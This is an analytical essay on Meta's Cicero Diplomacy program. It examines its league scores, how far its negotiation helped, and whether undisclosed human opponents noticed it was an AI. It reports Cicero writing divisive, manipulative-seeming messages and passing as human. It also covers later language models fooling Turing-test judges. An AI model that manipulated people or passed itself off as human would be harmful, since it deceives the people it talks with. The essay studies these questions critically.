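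Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that covered third parties or set a message's tone. They explain that these would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose, and might have put the language model in situations unlike its training data. They also acknowledge that Cicero had little control over when to reveal information, ask a question or explain its reasons.

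Cicero's language model could write divisive messages. The paper gives sample messages for a position in which Cicero, as England, plans to take Belgium with help from France and Germany. Cicero asks France to support the move. It asks Germany for the same support and adds that France will fall, now that Italy has turned aggressive. Cicero's intent contained only moves. The remark about France came from the language model, which had learned from millions of messages how players talk about their neighbours. If a human had written both messages, we might suspect a deliberate effort to use France while preparing Germany to turn on it.

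The value filter could have slightly favoured such remarks. If a draft with a rumour about France made Germany more likely to act in a way that helped Cicero, it would have scored higher and been less likely to be dropped. But the language model had to produce the rumour first, and Cicero could not plan a matching story for France.

This limit comes from Cicero's design, and later programs don't necessarily share it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a system that lets any large language model play full-press Diplomacy. After each negotiation, the system prompts the model to record its agreements and whether it intends to keep them, rate its relationships on a scale from enemy to ally, and update its goals. Because the model writes these notes in ordinary language and uses them when choosing its orders, they could include a plan to turn Germany against France. The design doesn't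 ensure that a model would produce such a plan or carry it out well.

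## What the 40 games against people measured

Meta tested Cicero on webDiplomacy.net, in a blitz league designed by members of the online Diplomacy community. In each of its 40 games, Cicero took one of the seven places and people took the other six. 82 people filled those 240 places, so many of them met Cicero more than once. The site hid usernames during play, so nobody could recognise an opponent from an earlier game. Meta did not tell the players that one of them was a program.

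Unless someone won outright first, a game stopped at the end of 1908, after eight game years.

### How the league scored a game

An outright winner scored 100% and everyone else scored nothing. Otherwise, the league used sum-of-squares scoring, in which each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the total of all players' squares. For example, if two players were eliminated and the other five finished with 12, 8, 6, 5 and 3 centres, the leader would score 144/278, or about 52%.

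| Centres | Centres squared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 52% |
| 8 | 64 | 23% |
| 6 | 36 | 13% |
| 5 | 25 | 9% |
| 3 | 9 | 3% |
| Total: 34 | 278 | 100% |

The leader holds 35% of the centres but gets 52% of the score. Squaring the centre counts rewards a player for getting ahead, even without an outright win.

A player's score also depends on how the other players divide the remaining centres. Eight centres score 23% on the board in the table, where one rival has 12. If the six rivals instead held 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3, the same eight centres would score 35%. A player therefore benefits when no rival gets far ahead, and gains more by taking a centre from the leader than from a weaker player. On the board in the table, the player with eight centres would gain 6.8 percentage points by taking one from the leader, but only 4.9 by taking one from the player with three.

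### Where Cicero finished

Cicero averaged 25.8%, a little more than the second-placed player gets in the example. Bakhtin and colleagues report that this put it in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. They also list every participant's average score in the games with Cicero, so readers can check how much the ranking depends on that cut-off.

| Minimum games played | Participants, including Cicero | Cicero's rank | Cicero in the top |
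|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10th | 12% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | 9% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | 9% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | 11% |

The announced figure is based on the cut-off most favorable to Cicero, but the other cut-offs give almost the same results. Leaving out people who played once is also reasonable, because one game is little evidence of anyone's skill. Of the 37 people who played a single game, six scored above Cicero's average and 13 scored zero.

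Only one person who played at least five games had a higher average score than Cicero. That player averaged 35% over 11 games, and Cicero played in all of them, so at least one opponent did very well in games with Cicero.

Eight of the league's games formed a tournament with 21 participants, which Cicero won. Participants could play at most six games, and the final ranking used the average of each participant's best three. This rule favors people who play often, since someone with six games can drop the worst three. Only six of the 21 played five or more. First place is a good result, but it adds little evidence beyond the 40-game average, which already includes these eight games.

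The published results don't include the number of games Cicero won outright. It can't have won more than ten, because an outright win scores one and its scores total about 10.3, and it may have won none. Outright wins are unusual, and a power that starts with three centres must gain another fifteen within eight game years. The average also doesn't show how often Cicero finished with the most centres. A player who always came a solid second could average 25.8%, and so could one who alternated between large leads and early elimination.

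### What "more than double" means

Meta AI said on its website that Cicero achieved more than twice the average score of its opponents. This is true, but the two scores are not independent measurements. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's 25.8% leaves 74.2% for the other six players, an average of 12.4% each.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, just over double the other players' average. In a seven-player game, a score of 25% is exactly double the others' average, because the other six players split the remaining 75% and so average 12.5%.

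A more natural comparison is with an equal share of the score, 14.3%. Cicero scored 1.8 times that. The ratio to the opponents' average is higher because every point Cicero gained came from its opponents and lowered their average.

The *Science* paper gives no margin of error for the 25.8%, but the team's simulations allow a rough estimate. One variant of Cicero also averaged 25.8% against six programs that imitated people, and Bakhtin and colleagues report a margin of plus or minus 1.5 points over 280 games. If that is a standard error, single-game scores had a standard deviation of about 25 points. The standard error over 40 games would then be about 4 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 18% to 34% for Cicero's long-run average in this league.

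This is only an approximation, because it assumes that scores against people vary about as much as scores against programs and ignores that the same people played repeatedly. However, DORA's 50 no-press games against people had a standard error of 3 points, which implies a fairly similar spread.

Even the bottom of the range is above an equal share, so luck probably doesn't explain Cicero's above-average score. The claim that Cicero doubled its opponents' average is much less certain, because its score would be 1.3 times their average at 18% and 3.1 times at 34%. The rankings are also uncertain, since an average over 11 games has a standard error of about 8 points. The player who averaged 35% may have been better than Cicero or may have been lucky.

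### Who the opponents were

A score in Diplomacy only measures strength relative to the people at the table. Answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official, the research team said the league included both newcomers and experienced players who had done well in other tournaments. Someone who said they had played in the league told the user edwardzachary785 that they had seen a wide range of skill, but nobody whom Diplomacy players would rank among the best. They later added that some people involved in testing and design were "pretty good". They called themselves a generally poor player and said they had done better than Cicero twice and worse once.

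The players' average scores give some idea of how uneven the field was. The 18 people who played at least five games each filled 129 of the 240 human places. Weighted by games played, they averaged 14.4%, almost exactly an equal share, even though Cicero took a quarter of the score. The other 64 people averaged 10.0%. Much of that gap is due to one player who averaged 35%. Without that player, the average for the more frequent players falls to 12.5%.

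Cicero's 25.8% therefore came partly from outscoring people who played once or twice and did badly. They may have been weaker players, or may have had a bad first game and not come back. Against only the regulars, Cicero would probably have scored somewhat less, though the averages can't show how much.

The ranking compares average scores, so it doesn't show how many people finished ahead of Cicero in at least one game. Nine of the 82 people had a higher average than Cicero, but six of them had played only one game. The nine did not necessarily beat Cicero in the games they shared, because its average covers all 40 games. Someone with a low average over several games could also have finished ahead of it once. In The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh therefore read too much into the ranking when he wrote that around 10% of the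 humans Cicero played had beaten it.

Walsh was right that Cicero was not superhuman, and he contrasted it with Go programs that would beat the human world champion 100 games to nil. No Diplomacy player could match that record against competent opponents, because six people can combine against one. A much stronger program than Cicero might still average well under 50%, particularly if the other players noticed how strong it was. In the article republished by USC ICT, Zhou Yu, a computer scientist at Columbia University, called it very exciting that an agent could reach "human parity" in a game of language and negotiation. Parity slightly understates how Cicero did against the league as a whole, but the results don't show whether it would have been level with the world's best players.

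### What the blitz format made easier

According to MetaAI_Official, the team first designed Cicero for games with 24-hour turns, then switched to blitz games with five-minute turns because a single slow game can take months and they could not have collected enough of them. A reader of *On the Diplomacy AI* suspected the main reason was that the language model could not have kept up a coherent conversation for longer. The two explanations are compatible, because the short turns that let the team collect 40 games in eight weeks also left players little time to talk.

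The team agreed that longer turns would have been harder for Cicero. In 24-hour games, people send about as many messages as in blitz, but much longer and probably more complex ones. Players would also have had time to question Cicero about its mistakes, which could have led it to make more. Its language models could read only a limited amount of text, typically the last few turns, and longer messages would have reached that limit sooner. In its paper, the team says that longer negotiation periods could be a further challenge and suggests that time pressure helped keep Cicero's errors from raising suspicion.

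Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on Cicero, thought that turns of 15 to 30 minutes might be the most demanding, because players would exchange long, complicated proposals and still reply quickly. The official tabletop rules allow about that much time, so Cicero's league results are weakest as evidence about what many people would consider the standard game. But its success doesn't seem to have depended on the five-minute limit alone, since Wongkamjan and colleagues gave players ten minutes in 2024 and still found that Cicero consistently outplayed them.

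The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a broader version of the objection in *On the Diplomacy AI*. He argued that the league's short turns, fixed end date and anonymous, one-off games suited Cicero so well that its success there was weak evidence about Diplomacy in general. He did not expect it to do well at a world championship with full-length turns.

A betrayal on the last turn carries no risk of revenge, so as the fixed end in 1908 approaches, players have less reason to keep a long alliance and more reason to seize an undefended centre. Mowshowitz thought many people notice this too late, or feel bound by loyalties that no longer earn points, while Cicero would adjust. Cicero did at least have the information to do so, because its value function received the game year and the scoring system as inputs. A fixed end also limits the damage from Cicero's failure to plan its relationships, since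 a betrayed neighbour has fewer years to retaliate.

The evidence on this point is mixed. One of the paper's authors replied on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog that stopping in 1908 rather than, say, 1910 had probably hurt Cicero, which handled endgames well. Another reader of the essay looked at the recorded game Mowshowitz had relied on, in which six copies of Cicero played one human, and noticed that the copies had missed at least two centres they could have taken on the final turn, Rumania for Turkey and London for Germany. Nobody seems to have tested the effect by playing the same league with a later or unannounced end date.

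Mowshowitz also thought the scoring rewarded turning on the leader and half-cooperating with players while fighting them, which in his experience people do badly and resent in others. He called the system rank scoring, but the games used sum-of-squares, which has a similar effect because taking a centre from the leader earns extra points. A program that recalculates its interests every turn and does not get angry has an advantage under such a rule.

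Mowshowitz's argument about anonymity is the most important of these for judging Cicero as a diplomat. Players who betray a neighbour must normally fear that the victim will spend the rest of the game on revenge. Cicero mostly did not take revenge. MetaAI_Official explained that many people pursue revenge even when it harms their own position, while Cicero was designed to take the actions best for itself, although it might retaliate as a human would when all its options were equally good. Opponents who did not know this presumably treated Cicero with the caution they would show any stranger. Mowshowitz concluded that Cicero got the protection of a reputation for revenge without weakening its own position to take revenge.

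The 40 games measured how well Cicero did before anybody could adapt to it. Players who knew how it behaved could have exploited that. In the recorded game, according to Mowshowitz, the human recovered from a bad start partly by asking what a bot would do, and by attacking when it was useful without worrying about annoying anyone. In the league, even someone who met Cicero 11 times had no way to know which of their six opponents it was.

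### How good were the moves?

Expert opinion on Cicero's tactics was mostly favourable, though much of it came from people connected with the project. Goff told Meta that Cicero was "ruthless", resilient and patient, according to *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a LessWrong post from the day of the announcement. The human in the recorded game was CaptainMeme, a professional Diplomacy player. The economics blog Marginal Revolution noted in *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022) that he hardly commented on the AI side and treated it as a game against six very good players.

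Mowshowitz disagreed, calling the play in that game "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy". For example, on one turn Cicero, playing France, fought for Belgium and moved a fleet to the Irish Sea. Mowshowitz thought it should also have carried an army across to England. The author who replied to him had placed third in that year's North American championship, and said France needed its armies at home against a hostile Germany. The author then consulted another expert, who judged the attack on Belgium a good move, at least some of the time, because it took a centre from France's main competitor. Mowshowitz said he had played only one tournament game himself, and he added the objections to his essay.

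The author had the stronger argument on tactics, and could support it with better evidence than one disputed turn. Diplodocus, a no-press program trained with a similar method, had come first in its 200-game tournament against people. Those games had no fixed end date, and the players knew that one of the seven in each game was a program, so neither the 1908 deadline nor players' ignorance that they faced a program can explain that result. The author also reported that experts generally thought Cicero's strategy was extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in its dialogue.

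If the experts are right, the 25.8% is weaker evidence of diplomatic skill. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who often criticise claims about AI, wrote in *What does Meta AI's Diplomacy-winning Cicero mean for AI?* (2022) that a Diplomacy player has to form alliances, persuade, threaten and occasionally deceive. But in the version republished by Communications of the ACM, they pointed out that Meta had already developed much of the game theory behind Cicero's choices in its work on no-press Diplomacy, which is played without negotiation. A program that chose moves as well as Cicero but negotiated unremarkably might also have finished well above 14.3%.

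## How much human cooperation Cicero won, and what it contributed

Support orders are the easiest kind of help to count, because the game record includes them all. Bakhtin and colleagues counted the supports between different players in Cicero's league games, then recounted after hypothetically replacing Cicero's orders with each of two alternatives. The first was what Cicero had planned at the start of each turn, before that turn's conversations. The second was what Diplodocus-High would have ordered in the same positions. Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, is the version of the no-press program Diplodocus that averaged 27% against people.

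| Average per game | Cicero's final orders | Cicero's plans before talking | Diplodocus-High | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports given to other players | 6.9 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Of these, supports for a move | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Supports for a move, given or received, where the move took place | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Supports, given or received, that changed an outcome | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

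Cicero supported other players as often as people did, but fewer supports matched the move the other player made. It gave or received 2.6 matching supports per game, compared with 3.5 for the humans in the same games. The gap per unit was probably wider, because Cicero scored twice as much as the average human and so probably had more units. Diplodocus-High would have offered the most support and achieved the fewest matches, as one would expect of a player that hasn't been told the others' plans.

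Talking made Cicero's orders fit better with the human players' orders, though the absolute gain was small. Over 40 games, the averages come to 83 matching supports with Cicero's earlier plans and 104 with its final orders, or about one extra every two games. Decisive supports, meaning those that changed an outcome, rose from 44 to 59. These totals include the supports Cicero gave, so people gave it at most about 1.5 decisive supports per game.

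The comparison can't show whether Cicero recruited anyone, because it changes only Cicero's orders and keeps the other players' orders as they were after the turn's negotiations. Suppose Cicero, as France, plans from the start to move from Burgundy to Belgium, and persuades Germany to support the move from the Ruhr. Germany's support fits both Cicero's original plan and its final orders, so the comparison shows no gain from talking. Now suppose Cicero planned to stay in Burgundy until Germany wrote to offer its support. Germany's support then fits only Cicero's final orders and counts as a gain, although Germany did the persuading.

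The counts also leave out truces and attacks on Cicero's enemies, which may have helped it more than support did. Bakhtin and colleagues have published the data behind their tables, so other researchers may be able to separate the supports people gave Cicero from the ones it gave them.

### Talking to programs

To test the effect of the messages, the team ran games between programs. In each pairing, one program played 280 games against six copies of another, 40 as each of the seven powers. The main opponents were imitation agents, which did no planning and copied the moves and messages of highly rated human players. An equal share of the score is again 14.3%.

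| Single player | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero without intents | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not reported |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | not reported |
| Cicero neither sending nor using messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
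| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent sending no messages | 1.1% | not reported |

Planning clearly helped, since one Cicero averaged a 32% score against six imitation agents, while one imitation agent averaged only 4.5% against six Ciceros. But Cicero did much worse against the imitation agents when it sent no messages. It scored slightly less than an equal one-seventh share, although it still read messages and planned its moves.

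This is weaker evidence for Cicero's diplomacy than it may seem, because the content of its messages made no visible difference. Cicero did at least as well without intents or nonsense filters, because it sent more messages. Bakhtin and colleagues plotted each version's score against the number of messages it sent and found an almost perfect correlation.

The imitation agents had learned from human games that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well. Among people, the good relationship presumably produces many of the messages. The agents responded to the messages alone by being friendly, so any program that wrote to them often enough could exploit them. An imitation model had made the same mistake when Russia thanked England for a promise that England never gave.

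People may share this weakness to some degree, if online players do read frequent messages as a sign of good faith. But a person who keeps getting friendly messages about impossible moves can notice and work with someone else. Sending copies of Cicero four times as many messages raised the sender's score by only 1.4 points, which the team considered negligible. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that games against imitation agents may be an unreliable way to judge changes to a program's dialogue.

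Cicero used the more talkative setting in the league, so its 32.0% score against imitation agents does not describe the version that played people. A variant with a value function trained only on human games averaged 25.8% against imitation agents, which is coincidentally the same as Cicero's league score. The 6.2-point difference shows how much Cicero gained from training its value function by self-play.

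### Playing people in silence

The no-press tournament shows how well a program can do among people when nobody talks. Both versions of Diplodocus scored higher than the top-ranked human among the 62, who averaged 25% over 13 games, though the gaps were well within the margins of error. A third program, BRBot, averaged 23% over 50 games. Bakhtin and colleagues had trained it to play as well as possible against a model of typical human moves.

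BRBot did well even though two of the three experts who reviewed its games rated its ability to cooperate as poor. The third thought it signalled to everyone at once, which is no more useful than signalling to nobody. The experts disagreed about Diplodocus-High. One rated its cooperation low, another rated it good, and the third found it very strong in one game but self-defeating in others. The expert who rated it low called its play boring and tactical, and predicted that this approach "will not hold up in press games".

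*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects expert players' accounts of the two programs, attributes part of Diplodocus's strength to how often it gave up areas that people would consider vital and pushed into areas that were easier to defend. A player can see the value of doing this without anyone's help.

Diplodocus scored 27% in no-press, close to Cicero's 25.8% in full-press, so a program can score about as well as Cicero did against a mixed field of people through its moves alone. This doesn't show that talking added nothing to Cicero's score. Silence is no disadvantage in a game where everyone is silent, but in full-press the other six players can agree to attack the one who never replies. The two events also had different participants and end dates.

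### A direct measure of persuasion

Wongkamjan and colleagues came closest to measuring whether Cicero could recruit human allies. In their 24 games, people filled 69 of the 168 places and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and told them they would face a program. Before each round of negotiation, players entered the orders they planned to give. The researchers could then compare those plans with the messages that followed and with the final orders. For Cicero, they used its recorded intents as the plans.

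With 27,665 messages to search, the team needed a program to find the moves people discussed. Annotators first translated 8,878 utterances from earlier human games into abstract meaning representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. About half of the utterances said nothing about moves. Training a parser on these examples raised its score for agreement with the annotators from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

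Under the paper's definition, an attempt at persuasion succeeds if the recipient's final orders include a suggested move that was not in their original plan. For example, Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden instead, and Germany sends it to Sweden. This is close to recruiting an ally, because the recipient does something they had not planned to do. But the move does not have to help the player who suggested it, and the recipient may have changed plans for another reason, such as a message from another player.

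About 8% of messages attempted persuasion, whether a human or Cicero sent them. The success rates were very different.

| Sender | Success with humans | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero therefore changed people's orders, but its suggestions succeeded about half as often as those of other people. The detection program was reasonably accurate. In a sample of about 4,800 messages that the team checked, 81% of the successes the program flagged were real, and it found 72% of the real ones. But the program looked back only to the previous message, so it missed agreements that players reached through longer discussion.

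Cicero partly made up for its lower success rate by writing more. People received 6,960 messages from Cicero and 2,276 from each other. At the reported rates, Cicero succeeded roughly 61 times and humans 38 times. But there were about twice as many Cicero-human pairs as human-human pairs. After adjusting for that, each Cicero changed a given human's orders about once every four or five games, and each human changed another's slightly more often, about once every four. These rough estimates suggest that a mediocre persuader can influence a partner nearly as often as a better one by sending more messages.

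The players knew that programs were present and became good at spotting them, so distrust of programs may explain some of the gap. In a survey with 42 responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, and 29% agreed. Asked about other players in general, 31% disagreed and 33% agreed. These answers fit poorly with Meta's claim that people often preferred working with Cicero, although that claim is based on league players who didn't know which of their neighbours was a program.

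People marked Cicero's messages as lies about twice as often as those of other humans, but this distrust doesn't seem to have come from an unusual number of broken promises. The researchers flagged a message as a broken commitment when its sender agreed to a move and then did not make it. They flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases in their accuracy check were real, so the difference is uncertain.

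Wongkamjan and colleagues describe Cicero's communication as more transactional than that of top human players, who build alliances. That fits a program whose messages start from orders for the current turn. But their detection method works on single moves and can't track a relationship over time, so this description rests partly on their reading of the games. Jonathan May, a co-author, was harsher in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, calling Cicero's talk over the course of a game "garbage" that did not reflect what it was doing. Cicero's low rate of broken commitments suggests that May's criticism goes too far, at least for the moves it promised.

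### Winning more while persuading less

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it filled 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. Comparing Cicero with people who played the same power is more informative. Cicero finished with more supply centres on average with all seven powers. The gap was smallest for Italy, at 4.1 centres to 3.9, and largest for Austria, at 7.9 to 1.0. Some of these averages are based on very few games. For example, only five people played England.

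A player who wins more and persuades less often is probably winning through better moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this with another 180 games, in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent messages normally in 60 games. In another 60, the researchers let through only messages about game actions, and in the last 60 they replaced the copies' messages with random ones from old games.

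The content of the messages made almost no difference. Messages restricted to game actions did best, but they gained only 0.2 centres over random messages, with a 95% range from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. By contrast, playing France rather than Russia was worth 2.8 centres. According to USC Viterbi, these experiments suggest that negotiation plays little part in Cicero's skill at the game.

That conclusion may be right, but no people played in these games. Copies of Cicero have little reason to punish a player for sending nonsensical messages, because each judges the other players largely by what would serve those players' interests that turn. A human might take offence or stop listening.

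Meta's simulations also suggest that staying silent can hurt Cicero's results even when it plays against copies of itself. One Cicero that neither sent nor used messages averaged 10.5% against six that talked, below an equal share of 14.3%. The six could make plans with each other that left it out. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, by contrast, most of the players were silent, so a copy that talked had only two others that could reply.

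### Cicero's moves and messages as advice

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero's moves separately from its messages by making it an adviser to human players. On each turn, the system randomly assigned every player to receive suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. The study covered 12 games and 1,070 player turns, and its 41 players ranged from veterans to people who had never played Diplomacy.

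The researchers then estimated how each kind of advice affected the number of centres a player gained or lost in a turn. Suggested moves helped and suggested messages on their own hurt, but the two together did best. All the effects were small. The coefficient for playing without any advice was about −0.05 centres per turn, which would add up to less than one centre over a typical 14-turn game.

The result for messages is hard to interpret because people rarely used them.

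| Advice accepted | Moves | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 6.4% | 3.4% |

These figures somewhat understate the influence of the suggested messages, since players often sent something similar in their own words. But the experiment mainly measured the effect of reading Cicero's suggestions, so it provides little evidence about what would have happened if Cicero had sent the messages itself.

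In one game, a player as Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, Cicero, which was advising the player, suggested deflecting the question. The player rejected the suggestion and asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, to support the Italian army there. Turkey agreed, and Italy held the city against Russia's attack. Cicero's suggestions had focused on Russia, while the player looked for a third party whose help would change the outcome.

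Gu and colleagues also found that the adviser sometimes recommended attacking a power the player wanted as an ally. They suggest that its advice may be less useful to players willing to give up some immediate advantage for a shared gain. Players often have to make that kind of sacrifice to win and keep human allies.

### The missing experiment

The strongest evidence from Cicero's games with people shows that its suggestions sometimes changed other players' orders and that it scored well. Nobody has measured how much those changed orders contributed to its score, and no published experiment has randomly blocked Cicero's messages in games with people to find out.

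Researchers have made a related comparison by having newer language models play each other with and without negotiation. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, OpenAI's o3 outscored another strong model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points on the benchmark's scale in games without negotiation. With negotiation, its lead fell to 0.65, which could easily be due to chance. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 ended with far fewer supply centres when negotiation was allowed. Negotiation can therefore reduce a good planner's advantage, perhaps by distracting it or by helping weaker players coordinate. This may also be true of Cicero, in which case it won despite having to negotiate.

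Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 more games in which Cicero could message people only about moves. That would be too few to settle the question. If single-game scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points, as the earlier estimate suggests, researchers would need roughly 100 games in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

A good version of the experiment would randomly assign Cicero in each game to write freely, send only greetings and small talk, or send nothing. The small-talk condition matters because people may attack a neighbour who never replies, and comparing free writing only with silence couldn't separate that reaction from the effect of losing Cicero's proposals. Cicero should read incoming messages in all three conditions, since it may gain as much from learning other players' plans as from influencing them.

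Players would also enter their planned orders before each round of talk, as they did in the 2024 games. Researchers could then see whether Cicero's proposals made people more likely to switch to orders that helped it, and whether its score rose. If people switched more often but the score stayed the same, Cicero would have recruited allies but done just as well without their help.

Another design could answer part of the question with far fewer games. On each turn, the researchers could block Cicero's messages to one randomly chosen neighbour and record whether that neighbour attacked Cicero, supported it or left it alone. An eight-year game has up to 96 combinations of a turn and a neighbour, so even 40 games would provide a lot of data on whether the messages produced help, though little on whether that help led to Cicero's wins.

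## Whether players noticed the AI, and why that matters

People who played against Cicero in the league had little warning that one of their opponents was a program. webDiplomacy.net had a general notice that the site took part in AI research and that some game modes let people play against AI agents, but Meta did not tell players when a game included one. After the research ended, the team told all the players about Cicero, asked permission to publish their conversations with it, and gave them a way to contact the researchers.

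In their paper's supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players about Cicero. They wanted to see how well it could pass as human when nobody knew to look for it. They also thought disclosure would make a fair evaluation harder, because people treat programs that talk differently from how they treat each other. They expected players to try to identify the agent, and then to be biased towards or against cooperating with it.

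### One suspicion in 40 games

No in-game message indicated that a player believed an AI was taking part. After one game, a player wrote in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead others in the league to detect Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude from this that Cicero passed as a human player with 82 people.

The apparent absence of accusations is some evidence that no player was sure Cicero was a program. Anyone who was sure had a reason to tell the others, because six players can gang up on one. But a player with only a vague doubt had little reason to use part of a five-minute turn typing it out, and one who had spotted Cicero might have preferred to exploit the knowledge quietly.

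The researchers would have had much better evidence if, after each game, they had told the players that one of their six opponents might have been a program and asked them to pick the most likely one. Across 240 human places, random guesses would have identified Cicero about 40 times. A much higher number would have shown that people had noticed something odd without mentioning it. The answers would also have shown how often people mistook each other for programs, which a count of spontaneous accusations can't show.

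Cicero made mistakes that might have given it away. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that these raised few doubts, partly because of the time pressure and partly because people sometimes make similar mistakes. Cicero once proposed a move to one of the paper's authors and then objected to it, which a person could also do after losing track of six conversations. Some of Cicero's habits were also common on the site. For example, it tended to call other players "he", and 75% of the pronouns the team counted in the site's messages were masculine, while only 1% were feminine.

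This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by giving players more time or by asking what they thought of particular messages.

### When researchers asked players to look

In their 24 games, where players knew to expect a program, Wongkamjan and colleagues also asked people to guess whether each opposing power was human. They measured the guesses with an F-score, which combines precision P (the share of a player's AI guesses that were right) with recall R (the share of the AIs that the player found):

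F = 2PR / (P + R)

Players' average F-score for identifying Cicero was 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 at the end of the game. First-time opponents reached 0.77, and those who had played against it before did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people could identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly, and that it can no longer pass as human once people know such programs exist.

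The scores are less impressive than they look because so many of the players were AIs. Each game had only two to four people, so copies of Cicero made up about two-thirds of each person's opponents. If the F-score counts the AIs as the players to find, someone who tossed a coin for each opponent would score about 0.57, and someone who marked every opponent as an AI would score about 0.79.

The players therefore began by doing roughly as well as if they had tossed a coin, and finished only slightly better than if they had accused everyone. They may have learned to recognise Cicero or become more willing to call any opponent an AI. Returning players may also have done better partly because they knew how many copies to expect. Separate figures for correct identifications and false accusations would help settle this, but the paper gives only the combined score.

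The players were not confident that they could identify every AI. Of 42 survey responses, 29% agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs" and 33% disagreed.

Wongkamjan and colleagues do not list the cues people relied on. One may have been the style of Cicero's messages, which they describe as transactional. Another may have been the number of messages, since Cicero sent about twice as many per country as people did. In 38% of survey responses, players disagreed that the AIs had communicated transparently, compared with 21% for human players. But players were rating the AIs they thought they had met, so their answers don't show what first made them suspicious.

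Asking the question also changes the test. A player who has to rate every opponent will examine an odd message that someone absorbed in the game might ignore. League players didn't suspect that a program was present, but players in the 2024 games had been warned and were trying to tell programs from humans. Each 2024 game also included several copies of Cicero, so players could notice that some of their opponents wrote alike. That was impossible in the league, where each game had only one copy.

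### Telling newer models from people

Cicero's language model was small and could only discuss Diplomacy. Newer models can pass as human in open conversation, even when a judge is trying to catch them. In the three-party version of the Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a program and has to say which is the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a study of this test with nearly 500 participants. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without those instructions.

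Ben Bergen, a co-author, thought that models could appear human but might be less able to work out how to do so themselves. A later test in Finland suggests that this is now less of an obstacle. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that human participants received and had it write its own instructions. They expected the model to do badly, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and three were undecided.

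There were too few judges to rule out a moderate ability to tell the AI from a human. Their reasons are more informative. They often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, and when they judged by language they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they tested for known limits of language models, but they tried this only 24 times and the advantage was not quite statistically significant.

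Time pressure doesn't explain these results. The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The American researchers also ran their test with 15-minute conversations instead of five-minute ones, and models still passed. Longer turns might have exposed Cicero in 2022, but they would protect players much less against a current model.

When people are paying attention to a shared task, as Cicero's opponents were, they may do no better at detecting AIs. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports an experiment in which people worked in groups with undisclosed AI teammates. They identified 30.8% of the AIs but also mistook 27.6% of the humans for AIs, so they were hardly more likely to suspect an AI than a person.

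People are better at detecting AI in some settings. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, and 60% of the time when it was a bot. Wellyanto and colleagues also built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of personal messages. When the author's friends and colleagues had to choose between the author and the system, they picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. That result is not clearly better than guessing, but it suggests that knowing somebody well may not be much of a safeguard in a short text conversation.

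### Hunting the agent

The team's clearest evidence that identity affects alliances comes from an earlier experiment with no-press Diplomacy. Several players said they had tried to find the agent so they could attack it. They often failed because, without messages, they could judge only by its orders. In full-press Diplomacy, players who knew that an agent was present could also have examined its messages.

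These players wanted to attack a neighbour because it was a program, whatever its position on the board or its behaviour towards them. An agent that people have identified might therefore lose potential allies before it makes an offer. Bakhtin and colleagues do not say how many players tried to find and attack the agent, or how much this hurt its results. The harm may have been small if these players usually picked the wrong target, and Diplodocus won its no-press tournament against people who knew a program was playing.

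Cicero's league results therefore concern an ally that players believed was human. A player who supported Cicero's army had good reason to think they were helping a person, who might be grateful for the favour or resent a later betrayal. If the player had known that Cicero was a program, they might have responded to the same message with a different order.

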